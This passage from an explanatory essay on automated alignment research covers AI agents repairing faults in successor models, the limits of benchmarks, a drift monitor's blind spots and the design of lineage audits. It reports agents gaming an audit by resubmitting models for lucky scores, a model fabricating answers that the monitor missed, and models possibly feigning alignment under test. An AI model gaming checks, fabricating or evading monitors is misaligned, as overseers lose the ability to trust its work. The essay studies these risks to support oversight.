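In another experiment, which resembles a step in a real lineage, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit that measured its success. The experiment therefore shows that a model can help repair known faults in a slightly stronger related model, but not that it can align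 that model in general.

The experiments also relied heavily on Claude models. Opus 4.8 agents did most of the research, another copy of Opus 4.8 approved their code, and Sonnet 4.6 conducted and graded the audits of the small models. A blind spot shared by these models could affect the repair, the approval and the final score. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. But Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so the count includes only cheating that it could recognise.

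### Faults that no benchmark scores

A later version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. A fault may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. The study's benchmarks averaged about 200 examples. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a test of that size has a 2 percent chance of showing it. A developer would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

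Repairing known faults might reduce unknown ones, but the evidence is limited. Training against several benchmarks for a fault improved the score on a hidden benchmark for the same fault, but training against only one did not generalise. Repairing one fault can also make another worse. The Sonnet 5 experiment therefore rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, but it had no way to reject a method that worsened a fault outside those ten.

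Side effects can also be too small for a check to catch. The best repair for each of the ten faults made the small models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The team's check allowed these repairs because its samples were too small to detect losses below roughly 11 to 13 points. If a developer used such a check in every generation and compared each model only with its predecessor, several successive losses of 10 points could go undetected.

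Some faults may also take much longer to test. In 48 hours, an agent can make at most 96 attempts if each training run takes half an hour, but only one if the fault takes two days of work to appear. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which faults the next one will have. Testers could then focus on the most likely faults, although a fault with no precedent would be the hardest to predict.

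In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that missing benchmarks are only part of the problem. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests and probes of a model's activations. If they misjudge what the results imply about alignment, automated research can contain systematic errors that nobody detects. People may also give too much weight to many results that share the same error.

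As with votes among copies of one model, adding more studies barely helps if they share a blind spot. If ten independent studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a fault, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared assumption makes them all miss it, the total rises to just over 5 percent. Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but wants people to keep working on the hardest problems themselves, because otherwise they won't know what to ask the agents for or how to judge the results.

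### What a drift monitor measures

A developer could also look for change in general, without naming the faults in advance. Sahoo and colleagues' monitor combines four measures into a Goal Drift Index:

index = 0.38·meaning + 0.29·distribution + 0.21·format + 0.12·vocabulary

The meaning term compares numerical representations of the first and latest answers. The distribution term measures how recent answers as a whole have shifted. The format term covers features such as length, number of lines and use of lists. The vocabulary term compares how often words appear. The team weighted the terms using people's judgments of drift in a small set of trial runs.

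They tested the monitor on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. Qwen3-8B revised its answers for up to 20 cycles, following a new prompt each time on what to improve. Code quality rose by 18 percent, mathematics by 17 percent and truthfulness by 4 percent. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 for each kind of task, below the alarm level of 0.44.

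Despite its name, the index measures changes in text rather than goals. In the paper's formulas, an answer with an unrelated meaning adds 0.19 through the meaning term, less than the 0.21 that doubling every format feature adds through the format term. "I deleted the file and told the user" may score as close to "I deleted the file and didn't tell the user", although the difference matters a great deal for safety. Correcting a wrong answer can also raise the index.

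The results on truthfulness show the same weakness. The model broke the team's explicit rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications, while the average index stayed below the alarm level. The rules caught these failures, but they can't catch failures that nobody thought to write a rule for. The team also didn't run a comparison without the monitor, so the experiment can't show that the monitor prevented drift. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that stopped changing within the limit, 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another.

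### Designing a lineage audit

An audit of a lineage should compare each model with the original target as well as with its predecessor. The comparison with the target shows how much error has built up, and the comparison with the predecessor helps find the generation in which it appeared. Small, steady changes are also easier to detect over several generations. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and the rate falls by 1 point in each generation. With 1,000 test questions per model, the difference between consecutive models typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so a 1-point fall is hard to see. After ten generations, the total fall is 10 points, while the chance variation is only about 1.6 points.

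To notice drift, developers need a written target and a set of cases that people judged before the lineage began. If they later change the target deliberately, they should record the change and keep the old version, so that nobody mistakes drift for a decision. They should also keep an old judge with fixed weights, because a judge that changes with the lineage may learn to accept the lineage's faults. They must keep some of the cases out of the training data and out of the models' reach, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark. They also need new cases, since models may learn to recognise the old ones.

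The audit should cover several contexts, including different system prompts, long tasks with tools, and situations that don't look like tests. It should report the fault rate in the worst context as well as the average. A fault that appears in 40 percent of answers in one context and never in 19 others averages only 2 percent.

Behavioural checks can also miss a trait that remains inside the model. In the owl experiment, a probe responded even under prompts that produced no mention of owls. Hubinger expects behavioural checks to become harder as models improve, but sees no similar reason why checks on a model's internal processing must. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test without being better at keeping the pretence out of its internal processing.

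A probe made for one model may fail on its successor, whose activations can represent the same trait differently. Even within one model, the chess filter's reliability depended on the form of the task. Auditors therefore need to recheck their probes in each generation.

Developers could test whether auditors can still notice drift by planting known faults in copies of each new model and counting how many the auditors find without knowing what to look for. If they found 18 of 20 in one generation and 11 of 20 a few generations later, the developer would have a warning that detection was getting worse, even if the audits of the real models still looked clean. Developers could also use these copies to measure how often a repair works. Hubinger expects the strongest evidence for future training methods to come from tests on deliberately flawed models like these, known as model organisms. But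 planted faults may be easier to find than faults that a capable model has learned to hide, so the measured detection rate is probably too high.
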